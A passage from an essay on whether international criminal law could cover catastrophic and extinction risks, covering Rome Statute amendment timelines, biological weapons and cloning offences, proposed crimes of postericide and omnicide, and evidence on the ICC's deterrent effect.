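- In the slow case, adoption takes four more years, about as long as states will have spent on the 2025 aggression amendment by their 2029 session.
- The first governments need a year to ratify.
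- Thirty ratifications take between six years, as with aggression, and a little over nine, at 3.2 a year.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Decision to take up the proposal | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Adoption | December 2027 | December 2031 |
| First ratifications | December 2028 | December 2032 |
| In force for the first states | December 2029 | December 2033 |
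| Thirty ratifications | 2033 to 2037 | 2037 to 2041 |
| Seven eighths of members, if the general rule applies | About 2060 | About 2064 |

If states attached the conditions they used for aggression, the Court could not prosecute anyone until at least a year after the thirtieth ratification and another decision by the members. That would mean 2034 at the earliest in the fast case and possibly 2042 in the slow one.

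Many proposals are never adopted, which is a worse outcome than slow adoption. A new crime concerning AI might also take longer than the precedents suggest, because states would have to agree on which risks are unreasonable. The Belgian and Swiss amendments did not raise a comparable question, since they extended familiar rules on warfare. But governments may find it easier to accept a crime aimed mainly at company executives than the crime of aggression, which exposes presidents and generals to prosecution for decisions about war.

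A catastrophe could speed up the amendment process, but the treaty would still require three months between notification and the Assembly's decision, and a year between a state's ratification and entry into force for that state. Even if the members called a special session, adopted the text at once and ratified it the same day, about fifteen months would pass before the new crime was in force for any state.

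Early coverage would also be patchy. If ten states had ratified the amendment, the Court could clearly hear a case about a leak in one of them caused by a citizen of any of the ten. But if a pandemic spread to other countries, defence lawyers could argue that deaths in a member state that had not ratified the amendment were part of a crime committed on its territory, so the exemption applied. Judges might respond by counting only the deaths in states that had ratified it. It would be safer for the drafters to address this in the definition, for example by making the crime complete when the pathogen escapes, so that the Court's jurisdiction does not depend on where the victims later die.

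## Biological weapons and human genetic alteration as international crimes

In 2017, the Assembly of States Parties adopted an amendment to the Rome Statute that makes it a war crime to use biological weapons. Other proposals would have gone further by making it an international crime to develop such weapons, or to clone or genetically alter human beings.

### Why the 1998 text left out biological weapons

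Negotiators at Rome removed draft language that covered chemical and biological weapons. Just Security explains that developing countries also wanted a ban on nuclear weapons, which developed countries opposed. A list without nuclear weapons would have punished the use of the weapons of mass destruction that a poor country could most easily make, but not the use of those held by the great powers. The delegates compromised by leaving out all three kinds of weapons.

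Lawyers later disagreed about how much the treaty's older bans on poison and gas cover. One bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The international lawyer Dapo Akande argued in *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?* (2013) that judges should read the treaty as prohibiting chemical weapons, though at the time only in wars between states. Others extended the argument to most biological weapons and thought the wording so clear that nobody needed to consult the drafting history. Kevin Jon Heller replied in *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that few drafting disputes are as well known. Just Security notes that Belgium tried to add both kinds of weapon to the treaty in 2010, which suggests that at least some members thought it did not already cover them.

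Akande's reading is plausible for chemical weapons but much weaker for germs. The drafters copied the words about gases from the 1925 Geneva Protocol but left out its separate ban on "bacteriological methods of warfare". The Elements of Crimes also require the substance to do harm through its asphyxiating or toxic properties. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, meets that test, but a virus kills by infecting people. Given the rule of strict construction, judges would probably have acquitted a general who spread smallpox if the only charge was using poison or gas.

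### The 2017 amendment

The ICC Assembly of States Parties adopted Belgium's text on 14 December 2017, together with bans on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The wording, as reproduced by ASIL, makes it a crime to employ weapons based on microbes, other biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers both natural and laboratory-made pathogens. The resolution added the crime to the treaty's lists for both international and civil wars, and the amendment binds only the members that accept it.

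*Amendment to the Statute of the International Criminal Court, amended article 8* (2017), in lagen.nu's Swedish copy of the Red Cross's treaty database, lists 30 parties to the amendment, which came into force on 2 April 2020. That is up from 22 in November 2024 but still less than a quarter of the Court's members.

Akande (2018), in *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*, describes a controversy before adoption over whether adding these weapons to the Court's statute was wise or even legal. The legal worry involves customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. If using a weapon is not a crime under those rules, the Court might try a foreign soldier under a law that the soldier's own country never accepted. This objection seems weak for biological weapons, which almost every government has renounced, although a rule that binds governments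 does not automatically make individuals criminally liable.

The amendment does make some prosecutions easier. A prosecutor need not show that civilians were the main target, so the new crime covers an army that infects enemy soldiers, which Article 7 might not. The definition also does not mention deaths or injuries, so a commander who uses an engineered pathogen is guilty of using the weapon whatever happens next, even if he believed it had only a small chance of spreading beyond the battlefield. The prosecution does not have to prove that he was virtually certain of a pandemic. States can therefore avoid the problem of recklessness by making the dangerous act itself the crime, if they can agree on which act to forbid.

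But the definition covers only use, and only in connection with an armed conflict. A government can develop and stockpile biological weapons without anyone committing this crime. A leak from a military laboratory does not count as using a weapon, even during a war. Members that have not accepted the amendment also keep the usual exemption for their nationals and territory. None of the three test cases meets the definition. The deliberate release takes place in peacetime, the managers in the reckless release use no weapon, and in the dangerous development case nobody has released anything.

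### What the Biological Weapons Convention leaves to governments

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, applies at a much earlier stage. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine or protection against disease. This test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, depends on a substance's purpose rather than a list of banned organisms, so it covers pathogens that nobody could have made in 1972.

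The Biological Weapons Convention binds states and leaves the punishment of individuals to national law. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) identifies several gaps. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit the banned activities on its territory but, unlike the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, does not explicitly require criminal penalties. Neither treaty requires a country to claim jurisdiction over a foreigner who made such weapons elsewhere and then entered its territory, and neither deals with extradition. When Meselson and Robinson wrote, only a minority of states had passed criminal laws on the subject.

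The United Nations Security Council closed part of this gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member, whether or not it has joined the treaties, to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not oblige members to prosecute or extradite foreigners for offences committed abroad, and it targets private groups, not officials working on a secret state programme.

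The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. Its members set up a group in the 1990s to negotiate verification measures, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly at present, and expect it would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. Without inspections, a prosecutor investigating a hidden weapons programme would have no official record to start from.

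### The Harvard Sussex draft

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Robinson of the University of Sussex had already drafted a treaty to fill these gaps. They began in 1996, consulted lawyers at Harvard and Cambridge, and published the text in December 1998. The *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing ... Biological or Chemical Weapons* would make it an offence for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use such weapons. It would also cover preparing or threatening to use them, building a factory intended for them, and ordering or helping others to do any of these things. "Person" includes companies in countries whose law allows them to be prosecuted.

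Under the draft, national courts would hear the cases. A government that found a suspect on its territory would have to prosecute or extradite that person, regardless of nationality or where the offence took place. Treaties on aircraft hijacking, hostage-taking and torture already work this way. Meselson and Robinson point out that Britain relied on the torture treaty when Spain sought the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. An international criminal court could also try these offences, but only if its own statute allowed it, so the draft would not itself have extended the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction.

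| | Biological Weapons Convention | 2017 amendment | Harvard Sussex draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound or liable | States | Individuals | Individuals and some companies |
| Making or keeping a weapon | Banned | Not covered | Crime |
| Deliberate release in peacetime | Left to national law | Not covered | Crime |
| Accident during peaceful research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
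| Court | National courts | International Criminal Court | National courts, and an international court if its statute allows |

The draft would have helped most with a plot that the police discover in time. If they arrested the group in the deliberate release case the day before the release, its members would already have committed several offences, and prosecutors would not need to prove an "attack" or an organisation's policy. The managers in the reckless release case would still escape liability if their work had a peaceful purpose.

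A firm that engineered a pathogen capable of ending humanity is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that no peaceful purpose justifies making one. The firm would answer that it was studying how to prevent a pandemic. It could also rely on the draft's defence for anyone who "reasonably believed" that the conduct was not prohibited, and a government licence would make that defence strong.

Lawyers and arms control specialists had tested an earlier version at Cambridge in May 1998. The notes of that meeting, the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), record several objections:

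- States without nuclear weapons might resent a treaty that criminalised the weapons of weaker countries and left nuclear arsenals alone.
- Governments might disagree about what counts as a peaceful purpose, so that one country could punish work that another regarded as innocent.
- People might build a plant that could serve either civilian or military ends without knowing how its owners would use it.
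- The threat of prosecution might discourage scientists from defecting from a secret programme.

Defenders of the draft had a fair answer to the first objection. Most countries had already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and the draft only extended those promises to individuals, whereas no comparable ban on nuclear weapons existed. The second objection is more serious, because people must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. The participants who discussed it faced a choice between a fixed list of organisms, which would be clear but soon out of date, and a broad definition, which would keep up with science but be somewhat less certain. The defence of reasonable belief, which one participant suggested at the meeting, reduces the unfairness to defendants but also makes convictions harder.

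The draft had some official support. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union legal working group in January 2002, and several delegations commented favourably. That April the British government listed a convention of this kind among eleven measures it was considering against biological weapons, and in November it said it was ready to see the draft taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the UN General Assembly's legal committee might agree a text within a year.

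Governments never turned the draft into a treaty, probably in part because they chose a quicker route. The Trench's *Taking stock of the CW ban* describes how states responded to fears of chemical terrorism by emphasising national responsibility, which Resolution 1540 then extended to all UN members. The Security Council could impose that duty at once, whereas a new convention would have needed years of negotiation and ratification. The disagreements at Cambridge also suggest negotiations would have been harder than the sponsors hoped.

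The Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* still presents the draft as a possible basis for future law, and says that no international law holds individuals criminally liable for what the two weapons conventions prohibit. That is still broadly true of developing and stockpiling the weapons, but since the 2017 amendment it is no longer entirely true of using biological weapons in war.

### The proposal to criminalise cloning and inheritable changes

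A second group of proposals concerned techniques that might change the human species without killing anyone. The birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, had made human cloning seem possible. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which would require its members to ban starting a pregnancy with an embryo that was cloned or intentionally given heritable genetic changes.

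Annas and colleagues called these techniques "crimes against humanity of a unique sort", because they could alter human nature, on which human rights depend. They acknowledged that the law did not yet recognise them as international crimes. They wanted governments to create two new crimes, one for each type of pregnancy, and thought the International Criminal Court should have jurisdiction over both. But they thought this might not be possible soon, and considered establishing the crimes more important than widening the Court's definition of crimes against humanity.

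Annas and colleagues' most unusual argument was that cloning could lead to genocide. They expected cloning to lead to attempts to make "better" children, which, if successful, might produce a new species or subspecies. Its members might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, or ordinary humans might kill them first out of fear. Annas and colleagues therefore described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They also held that, without a decision by a body representing everyone on Earth, no scientist or company has the moral right to redesign humans, any more than to design a new lethal virus.

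This prediction comes true only if the techniques work, enough parents use them, their descendants form a separate group, and one group turns on the other. Criminal law already covers the murder and enslavement that would follow. The argument from safety is stronger. Nearly all scientists thought it unsafe to attempt a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, and the children could not consent to the experiment. However, this argument justifies a ban only while the danger lasts. A 2002 report by the American National Academies, which Annas and colleagues cite, supported a legal ban on reproductive cloning but recommended reviewing the science behind it within five years. The Rome Statute's amendment procedure is far too slow for a crime that might need revising that often.

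### France's crimes against the human species

In April 2003 Jean-Pierre Brard, a French member of parliament, asked whether France would propose adding reproductive cloning to Article 7. The foreign ministry replied, in *Question écrite n° 17056* (2003), that cloning violated human dignity and in that respect resembled a crime against humanity, but was not an attack on a population. The Court could therefore try it only if states amended the treaty. The ministry misstated the treaty's requirement as a "massive and systematic" attack, but cloning would not meet the actual requirement either.

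France instead created a separate category in its own law. The 2004 bioethics law placed "crimes against the human species" directly after crimes against humanity in the criminal code, according to AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004*. The two main offences are eugenic practice aimed at organising the selection of people and intervention intended to produce a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. The wording of the second appears in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code*. Such cloning carries 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million, whereas the penalty for cloning embryos for therapy is given as seven years in an official answer from the Assemblée nationale. Joining a group that has taken material steps to prepare either of the main crimes can bring a life sentence, according to a parliamentary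 question in the Assemblée nationale.

These offences are a useful precedent for a crime of dangerous development. A person commits the cloning offence by carrying out the procedure with the forbidden aim, even if no child is born, and the prosecution need not identify a victim or an attack. France could define the offence this way because the forbidden act is fairly easy to describe. It would be much harder to define an AI system or a pathogen that nobody may build.

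The French offences are also narrower than the 2002 proposal. The 2004 crimes cover only eugenics and cloning, although the civil code forbids changing genetic characteristics to modify a person's descendants, except for research into preventing and treating disease (French Business Law, *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code*).

### Objections and the failure of a worldwide ban

France and Germany had also started negotiations at the United Nations on a treaty against reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) records that the General Assembly's legal committee voted on 6 November 2003 to suspend them for two years, by 80 votes to 79 with 15 abstentions. Hardly anyone defended cloning babies, and the main dispute was over whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, as the United States and Costa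 Rica wanted and many other countries opposed. Lucentini's *Group petitions UN on cloning* (2003) reports that a month before the vote, with talks already deadlocked, campaigners had asked the UN to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice declaring cloning a crime against humanity. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

Some critics objected to using criminal law. *Human Cloning Ban & Human Rights* argues that someone will eventually clone a human whatever the law says, and that a ban alone would leave the resulting person's legal status unclear. This is a real risk if the law describes cloning as an offence against the species, because the child might seem to be the product of a crime against everyone else. A ban could avoid this by stating that cloned people have the same rights as other people.

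Others defended a right to reproduce. The American lawyer John Robertson thought the law should protect cloning at least when it was someone's only way of having a genetically related child. Annas and colleagues replied that a genetic link cannot be all that matters. A man's identical twin could provide the same link by having a child with the man's wife, they argued, but few people would say this fulfilled the man's right to reproduce. Invoking human dignity does not settle the question, because both camps appeal to human rights, as indicated by the title of Marks (2013), *Human Rights Assumptions of Restrictive and Permissive Approaches to Human Reproductive Cloning*.

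The case for criminalising all inheritable genetic changes has weakened as gene editing has improved. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* (2018) separates objections to particular uses, which weigh risks against benefits, from objections to germline engineering in itself. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention takes the second approach and forbids intentional changes to a descendant's genes even to prevent a fatal disease. An international crime with the same scope could criminalise a doctor who safely prevented a deadly inherited illness. A narrower crime covering only reckless or unapproved experiments would avoid that result, but it would no longer rest on the claim that altering the species is wrong in itself.

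In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, the first known gene-edited children. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. His conduct matched one of the two crimes that Annas and colleagues had proposed, but China could punish it under ordinary medical law, without an international court.

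### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

Recent efforts to restrict dangerous biology have mostly relied on other tools. In May 2025, an American executive order on hazardous pathogen research required agencies to make compliance a condition of federal grants. Institutions can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding if their researchers break the rules. This is a serious threat to universities but would deter a privately financed company much less.

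Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that governments not permit, and funders not support, research aimed at creating such bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Their article did not propose an international crime.

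A crime of creating mirror bacteria would resemble the French cloning offence more than the 2017 amendment. It could apply in peacetime, before any release, to scientists who meant no harm. It would also be easier to define than a crime covering most other kinds of dangerous development, because a mirror organism differs chemically from all known life. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well, because researchers might sincerely want to make the bacteria for peaceful purposes.

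## Proposed crimes of endangering or destroying humanity, 2010 to 2021

A ban on creating mirror bacteria would address one known danger. Between 2010 and 2021, lawyers and philosophers proposed three broader crimes that would cover threats to people's long-term survival from any technology: crimes against future generations, postericide and omnicide. The proposals differ on what the accused must have intended and whether anyone must have been harmed.

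### Crimes against future generations

The World Future Council, a foundation based in Hamburg, began work on a new international crime in 2006. According to its *Crimes against Future Generations*, the former International Court of Justice judge Christopher Weeramantry, the campaigner Bianca Jagger and the lawyer Marie-Claire Cordonier Segger led the project. Common Dreams' *Crimes Against Future Generations Need to Become Taboo* (2009) reported that they presented the idea to 120 experts in Montreal in May 2009. The legal scholar Sébastien Jodoin published a full definition of the crime and the case for it in 2010.

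The definition has two parts, like that of crimes against humanity. The accused must commit one of ten listed acts and know of a "substantial likelihood" that it will have severe consequences for the long-term health, safety or means of survival of an identifiable group. The acts include forced labour, large-scale embezzlement, destroying food or water sources, forced evictions, keeping people out of schools and universities, severe damage to the environment, and unlawful pollution with dangerous substances or organisms. The tenth covers similar acts that intentionally and gravely imperil a group's health, safety or survival. A group can be defined by location as well as by nationality or religion, so the residents of a city would qualify.

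Despite the name, nearly all the victims of these crimes would be alive today. The acts harm people now, but their likely long-term effects would make them international crimes. Only the item on environmental damage requires no present human victim.

The mental element requires less than the near-certainty in Article 30. The drafters took "substantial likelihood" from the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule on people who order crimes, and under Jodoin's commentary, someone who knowingly took the risk of severe long-term consequences would also be guilty. This lower standard applies only to the long-term effects, so a prosecutor would presumably still have to prove under Article 30 that a polluter meant to pollute.

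Jodoin mainly argued that the proposal adds little to what international law already forbids. Most of the listed acts breach human rights or environmental treaties, or are already crimes in wartime, so the new crime would mainly extend individual punishment to peacetime. Crimes against humanity developed similarly, as they had to be linked to war at Nuremberg but no longer have to be. Jodoin also argued that if all human rights are equal, international criminal law should not protect mainly civil and political ones. This is less persuasive, because two rights can be equally important even if only some violations of them justify an international trial. It is not obvious, for example, that a minister who closes universities should be tried in the same court as one who organises a massacre.

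### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime of postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". According to the abstract, the conduct must also be systematic.

McKinnon considers humanity near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process fit to reduce the world's population quickly or to kill everyone within a short time. People commit postericide by starting such a mechanism or making an existing one worse. Near extinction does not always require a small population or an imminent end. If a particle accelerator were going to create a black hole tomorrow, humanity would be near extinction today with billions of people alive. Early humans in Africa, who may at one time have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, were near extinction because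 a disease could easily have wiped them out, although their extinction was not imminent. A tiny population might also be quite safe, for example if a benign AI managed its reproduction.

Nobody can calculate exactly how much a given act raises the chance of extinction. McKinnon answers this difficulty with three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue. When all three hold, Shue thinks people should ignore questions of probability above some minimal level:

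- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss is significantly likely, because the mechanism behind it is well understood and the conditions for it are building up.
- Preventing it would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and other demands on resources.

These conditions suit climate change better than AI. McKinnon places AI and synthetic biology among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory behind them, so it is doubtful that they meet the condition of a well-understood mechanism. A prosecutor could call experts to explain how an AI system might escape control and kill people, but the defence would need only to show that other experts reasonably disagreed.

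### Why the wrong does not depend on total extinction

One possible reason near extinction is bad is that it may lead to total extinction, just as smoking may lead to cancer. McKinnon considers several reasons why total extinction might be bad. One is that the survival of the species might be valuable in itself. Derek Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, partly because it would also end all future experience and progress in knowledge. Samuel Scheffler imagined an asteroid that would destroy the Earth 30 days after one's own death, and argued that people who knew this would happen would lose their reasons to care about much of what they do now.

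McKinnon thinks some of these views may be true but does not rely on them, because international criminal law does not exist to protect scientific progress or people's sense of purpose. She bases her argument on human security, which includes reliable access to food, health and safety from violence. Security also depends on the future, since being safe today is worth little to someone who will be in danger tomorrow. An extinction mechanism therefore destroys security for everyone living under it, whether or not humanity actually goes extinct.

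This means that a court trying someone for McKinnon's crime of postericide would not have to settle a difficult dispute about people who will never exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have argued that preventing future people from being born does not make it wrong to cause extinction. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges their reasoning.

McKinnon treats security as a public good, like clean air, to avoid implying that people have a duty to reproduce. If most people freely decided to have no children, humanity would approach extinction within about a century. If each person owed security to every other, each of them would therefore have had a duty to have children. The requirement of wrongful conduct also keeps ordinary people's choices out of the crime.

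### Why McKinnon would make it an international crime

McKinnon relies partly on the theory that international criminal law exists to protect basic human rights when states fail to. The philosopher Larry May adds that an international crime must harm humanity as a whole, which usually means attacking people because they belong to some smaller group. Postericide would fail May's test because it endangers people simply as humans. McKinnon rejects that part of the theory and prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman's version, which requires only that violations of basic rights be widespread or systematic.

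The other theory, which McKinnon takes from Antony Duff, treats a criminal trial as a way for a community to call a wrongdoer to account. In an international trial, that community is humanity. People who endanger its survival could be answerable to future people. They could also be answerable to people alive now, because people owe it to one another, among other things, to preserve just institutions for those who come later.

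Both theories support making postericide a crime, but they would also support many other new crimes. McKinnon accepts that a tyrannical world government or desperate global inequality could also damage human security on a huge scale. Her argument therefore gives states a reason to allow a crime of postericide, but it does not show that they should add it before other candidates.

The proposed crime of postericide resembles drunk driving. A prosecutor has to show only that a drunk driver had more than the permitted amount of alcohol in their blood, not that they were about to hit someone. Likewise, the prosecution in a postericide case would have to show that the accused's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism. McKinnon slightly overstates the novelty of this in writing that international criminal law has no precedent for endangerment offences, because medical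 experiments that seriously endanger a prisoner's health are already a war crime. However, nothing in the Rome Statute punishes creating a danger to the public at large.

### The president and the solar shield

McKinnon gives two simplified examples, both about climate change. In one, a narcissistic American president who believes that climate change is a Chinese hoax withdraws the country from the Paris Agreement. China then leaves too, the agreement becomes ineffective and the world eventually warms by 7°C.

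In the other, a fossil fuel company quietly pays for research on spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. By 2100 the world has warmed by 4°C, and governments pay the company to use the technology while they phase out fossil fuels. Temperatures stabilise, but emissions barely fall. Within 50 years a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying suddenly stops and warming jumps to 7°C or more.

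McKinnon presents these as settings in which postericide could happen and does not say who would be guilty, which would be hard to determine. She defines recklessness as ignoring a danger one knows is impermissible, so a president who sincerely thinks the danger is a hoax might be innocent, while a better-informed president who did the same thing would be guilty. In the other scenario, the company's founders may be long dead when the spraying stops, and its last managers may have had no money to continue.

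McKinnon also leaves open what burdens prevention through criminal law would impose, whether any real conduct meets the definition, how groups can commit the crime, what would excuse it and how to punish it. She adds that states might reject the crime on practical grounds even if the moral argument succeeds. It might weaken an already fragile legal system, and it might lead rich and powerful offenders to hide what they are doing, which would make the danger worse.

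### Omnicide

In 2021 Émile Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, argued that a separate treaty should make omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, a crime. Torres thought this was urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could enable many governments and private actors to cause human extinction on their own.

Torres's earlier Nautilus essay, *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), describes how massacres require fewer and fewer killers. It quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people write the software for millions of tiny armed drones and send them to a city by truck. Torres estimates that if one drone in ten found its target, the three could kill about a million people. The essay acknowledges that defensive technology might develop faster and make such attacks very difficult.

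Torres regards omnicide as distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. The Rome Statute's wording supports this view well, since a lone virologist trying to exterminate the human race would commit neither crime. Omnicide also differs in its effects, because even the worst genocide leaves people elsewhere who can remember the victims and punish the killers.

Torres offered a foundation for further research, not a complete theory, so important details remain unsettled. A definition that required the death of all humans would be useless, but states could model omnicide on genocide, which a person can commit by killing a single member of a group with intent to destroy the group. They could define omnicide as killing anyone with intent to destroy humanity, and also punish attempts and conspiracy.

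Requiring intent makes omnicide the easiest of the three proposals to defend, since hardly anyone would claim a right to exterminate humanity. It might also make the crime more acceptable to nuclear powers. A president who orders a massive nuclear strike normally wants to win or deter a war, so would not be guilty of omnicide even if the resulting nuclear winter killed nearly everyone. The same order could count as postericide, which gives nuclear powers a strong reason to oppose McKinnon's proposal. But requiring intent also excludes people who risk destroying humanity for profit.

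### The test cases under each proposal

| | Crimes against future generations | Postericide | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | A group's long-term health, safety and survival | Human security | Humanity's survival |
| Mental element | Knowledge that severe long-term effects are substantially likely | Intention or recklessness | Intent to destroy humanity |
| Harm needed before prosecution | Usually | No | Unsettled |
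| Deliberate release | Yes | Only if the pathogen could bring humanity near extinction | Only if the group wants everyone dead |
| Reckless release | Possibly | Only if the pathogen or AI system could bring humanity near extinction | No |
| Dangerous development | Probably not | Possibly | No |

The deliberate release fits the definition of crimes against future generations well, because the group unlawfully spreads dangerous organisms among the residents of several cities. The prosecution would not need to prove that an organisation or a policy existed, so the crime would also cover a lone attacker.

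The reckless release is harder to fit into that definition because "releasing" organisms suggests a deliberate act, and the managers only failed to prevent an escape. If they then hid the leak, a prosecutor could use a different item on the list, which covers endangering a group's health by withholding information essential for preventing illness. An AI system is neither a substance nor an organism, so the AI version of the case would probably depend on the open-ended last item, which requires the accused to imperil people intentionally.

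Postericide does not cover most large disasters. A firm that recklessly released a pathogen capable of killing ten million people would not be guilty of it if the pathogen could not plausibly threaten human survival. States that wanted to punish such a release would need a crime with a lower threshold of harm.

Postericide is the only one of the three that might cover dangerous development. The leaders' belief that they have a one in ten chance of ending humanity is strong evidence that they are reckless, but weaker evidence that their system is fit to cause near extinction, which the prosecution would have to prove separately. If the leaders were wrong about what the system could do, they would have been willing to endanger humanity but would not have endangered it. McKinnon's definition also leaves judges to decide when such a risk is justified, and at what point in the system's development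 the crime is complete.

### Whether future people can have rights now

A common objection to crimes against future people is that those who do not exist cannot have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists among its subject's central questions whether present generations can owe duties of justice to future ones. The non-identity problem is part of the difficulty. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a person born in a ruined world might never have existed if governments had acted differently. If that person's life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

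The objection only slightly weakens the three proposals. Most crimes against future generations have living victims, and an attempt to kill everyone is an attempt to kill people who already exist. McKinnon can rely on what present people owe one another. Criminal law can also protect people who are not yet born without deciding whether they have rights today. Someone who plants a bomb with a hundred-year timer in a school endangers children, even though none of them has been born yet. The objection is strongest against the item on severe environmental damage, if that item is justified only by the welfare of distant generations.

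### Vague definitions and shared risks

The legality principle is a more serious problem, because people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. A discussion in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* argues that a new crime needs a clear gravity threshold and a clear rule on intent.

Campaigners' summaries of crimes against future generations are vaguer than the draft definition. The draft requires one of ten listed acts, but a short version from the World Future Council covers "any human activity" carried out with knowledge that severe consequences are likely. *End Impunity for Crimes against Future Generations* describes the crimes still more loosely, as actions that "could" cause irreversible environmental damage or gravely imperil a population. A World Future Council campaign page lists bottom trawling, nuclear weapons, denying girls an education and "casino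 finance" as examples. These are all serious complaints, but the definition is too vague for a banker to know which trades would be criminal.

Postericide is vague in a different way, because no one has statistics on human extinctions to show which conduct is "fit to bring about" one. Governments can set a limit for drunk driving because they have statistics on how often drivers crash with different amounts of alcohol in their blood. Drafters could replace "fit to bring about" with a list of forbidden activities, such as creating mirror bacteria. The crime would then be clearer, but it would not cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of, which is much of the reason for having a general crime. The AI-specific bans that campaigners have proposed since 2023 are similarly clearer but narrower.

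Responsibility for extinction risks is also often shared among many people. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, and several companies may be racing to build the same AI system. McKinnon replies that ordinary people do nothing wrong, and that only agents with unusual influence, such as governments and large companies, can commit postericide. Under this rule, someone who drives to work would not be guilty, but it is still unclear how to judge one oil company among dozens. The problem is less serious for AI if each company's system could cause a catastrophe by itself. A court could then judge each company's leaders on their own conduct, as it could judge two drunk drivers on the same road without deciding which was more likely to cause a crash.

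### Who would be left to hold a trial

Human extinction would leave no judges to convict whoever caused it, and even near extinction would probably leave no working court in The Hague. A law against either can therefore only be useful beforehand, by deterring people, allowing the police to stop them, or changing what people regard as acceptable.

The need for deterrence affects how states should define the crime. Suppose a company's leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity. A law that punishes them only if the catastrophe happens cannot deter them, because nobody would be left to prosecute or punish. An endangerment offence could punish them in the other 90 per cent of cases, when humanity survives, so it has at least some chance of deterring them.

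McKinnon herself puts less weight on prosecutions. In The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*, she notes that international criminal law "notoriously lacks teeth" and that most architects of genocide never reach the Court. She still thinks the concept of genocide has changed people's moral outlook, and she hopes the concept of postericide could do the same.

### Evidence on whether the Court deters atrocities

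In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) tested the Court's effect on the intentional killing of civilians. They studied the period from 1989 to 2011, covering 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945 and 264 rebel groups. They took death counts from a database of media reports and used statistical models to control for other influences, including civil war and whether a country was a democracy.

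Jo and Simmons estimate that a government that had joined the Court would have killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by a government outside it. Government killings also fell when the Prosecutor's Office opened more inquiries and sought more arrests, and when states wrote international crimes into their national law. Membership made no clear difference to killings by rebels, but each additional action by the prosecutor per year, averaged over three years, was associated with about 17% fewer of them.

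Jo and Simmons think fear of prison explains only part of this. Governments and rebels may also fear losing foreign aid, allies or public support. Consistent with this, foreign aid and growing numbers of human rights groups were associated with larger reductions in government killing in states that had joined the Court than in states that had not.

The main weakness of the study is that governments choose whether to join the Court. Those that were already becoming less violent may have been more willing to join, in which case membership would reflect the improvement rather than cause it. Jo and Simmons compared otherwise similar members and non-members to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain. They also measured the prosecutor's activity with one worldwide count per year, so any other global change in those years could produce the same pattern.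 They controlled for the period after the Court opened and found little overall trend in battle deaths, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their data end before the Court's first conviction. In their summary on OpenGlobalRights, they describe the evidence as just enough to justify international support for the Court.

Later findings are mixed. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) reviews a study by Courtney Hillebrecht, which found that conduct in Libya improved immediately after the Court issued statements and arrest warrants. In Kenya, joining the Court had little effect on state violence, but violence declined after the prosecutor opened an investigation. James Meernik, however, found that deadly repression of protests had increased in several countries under investigation, and Michael Broache and Juhi Kore found that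 the Court's involvement may worsen sexual violence by government forces.

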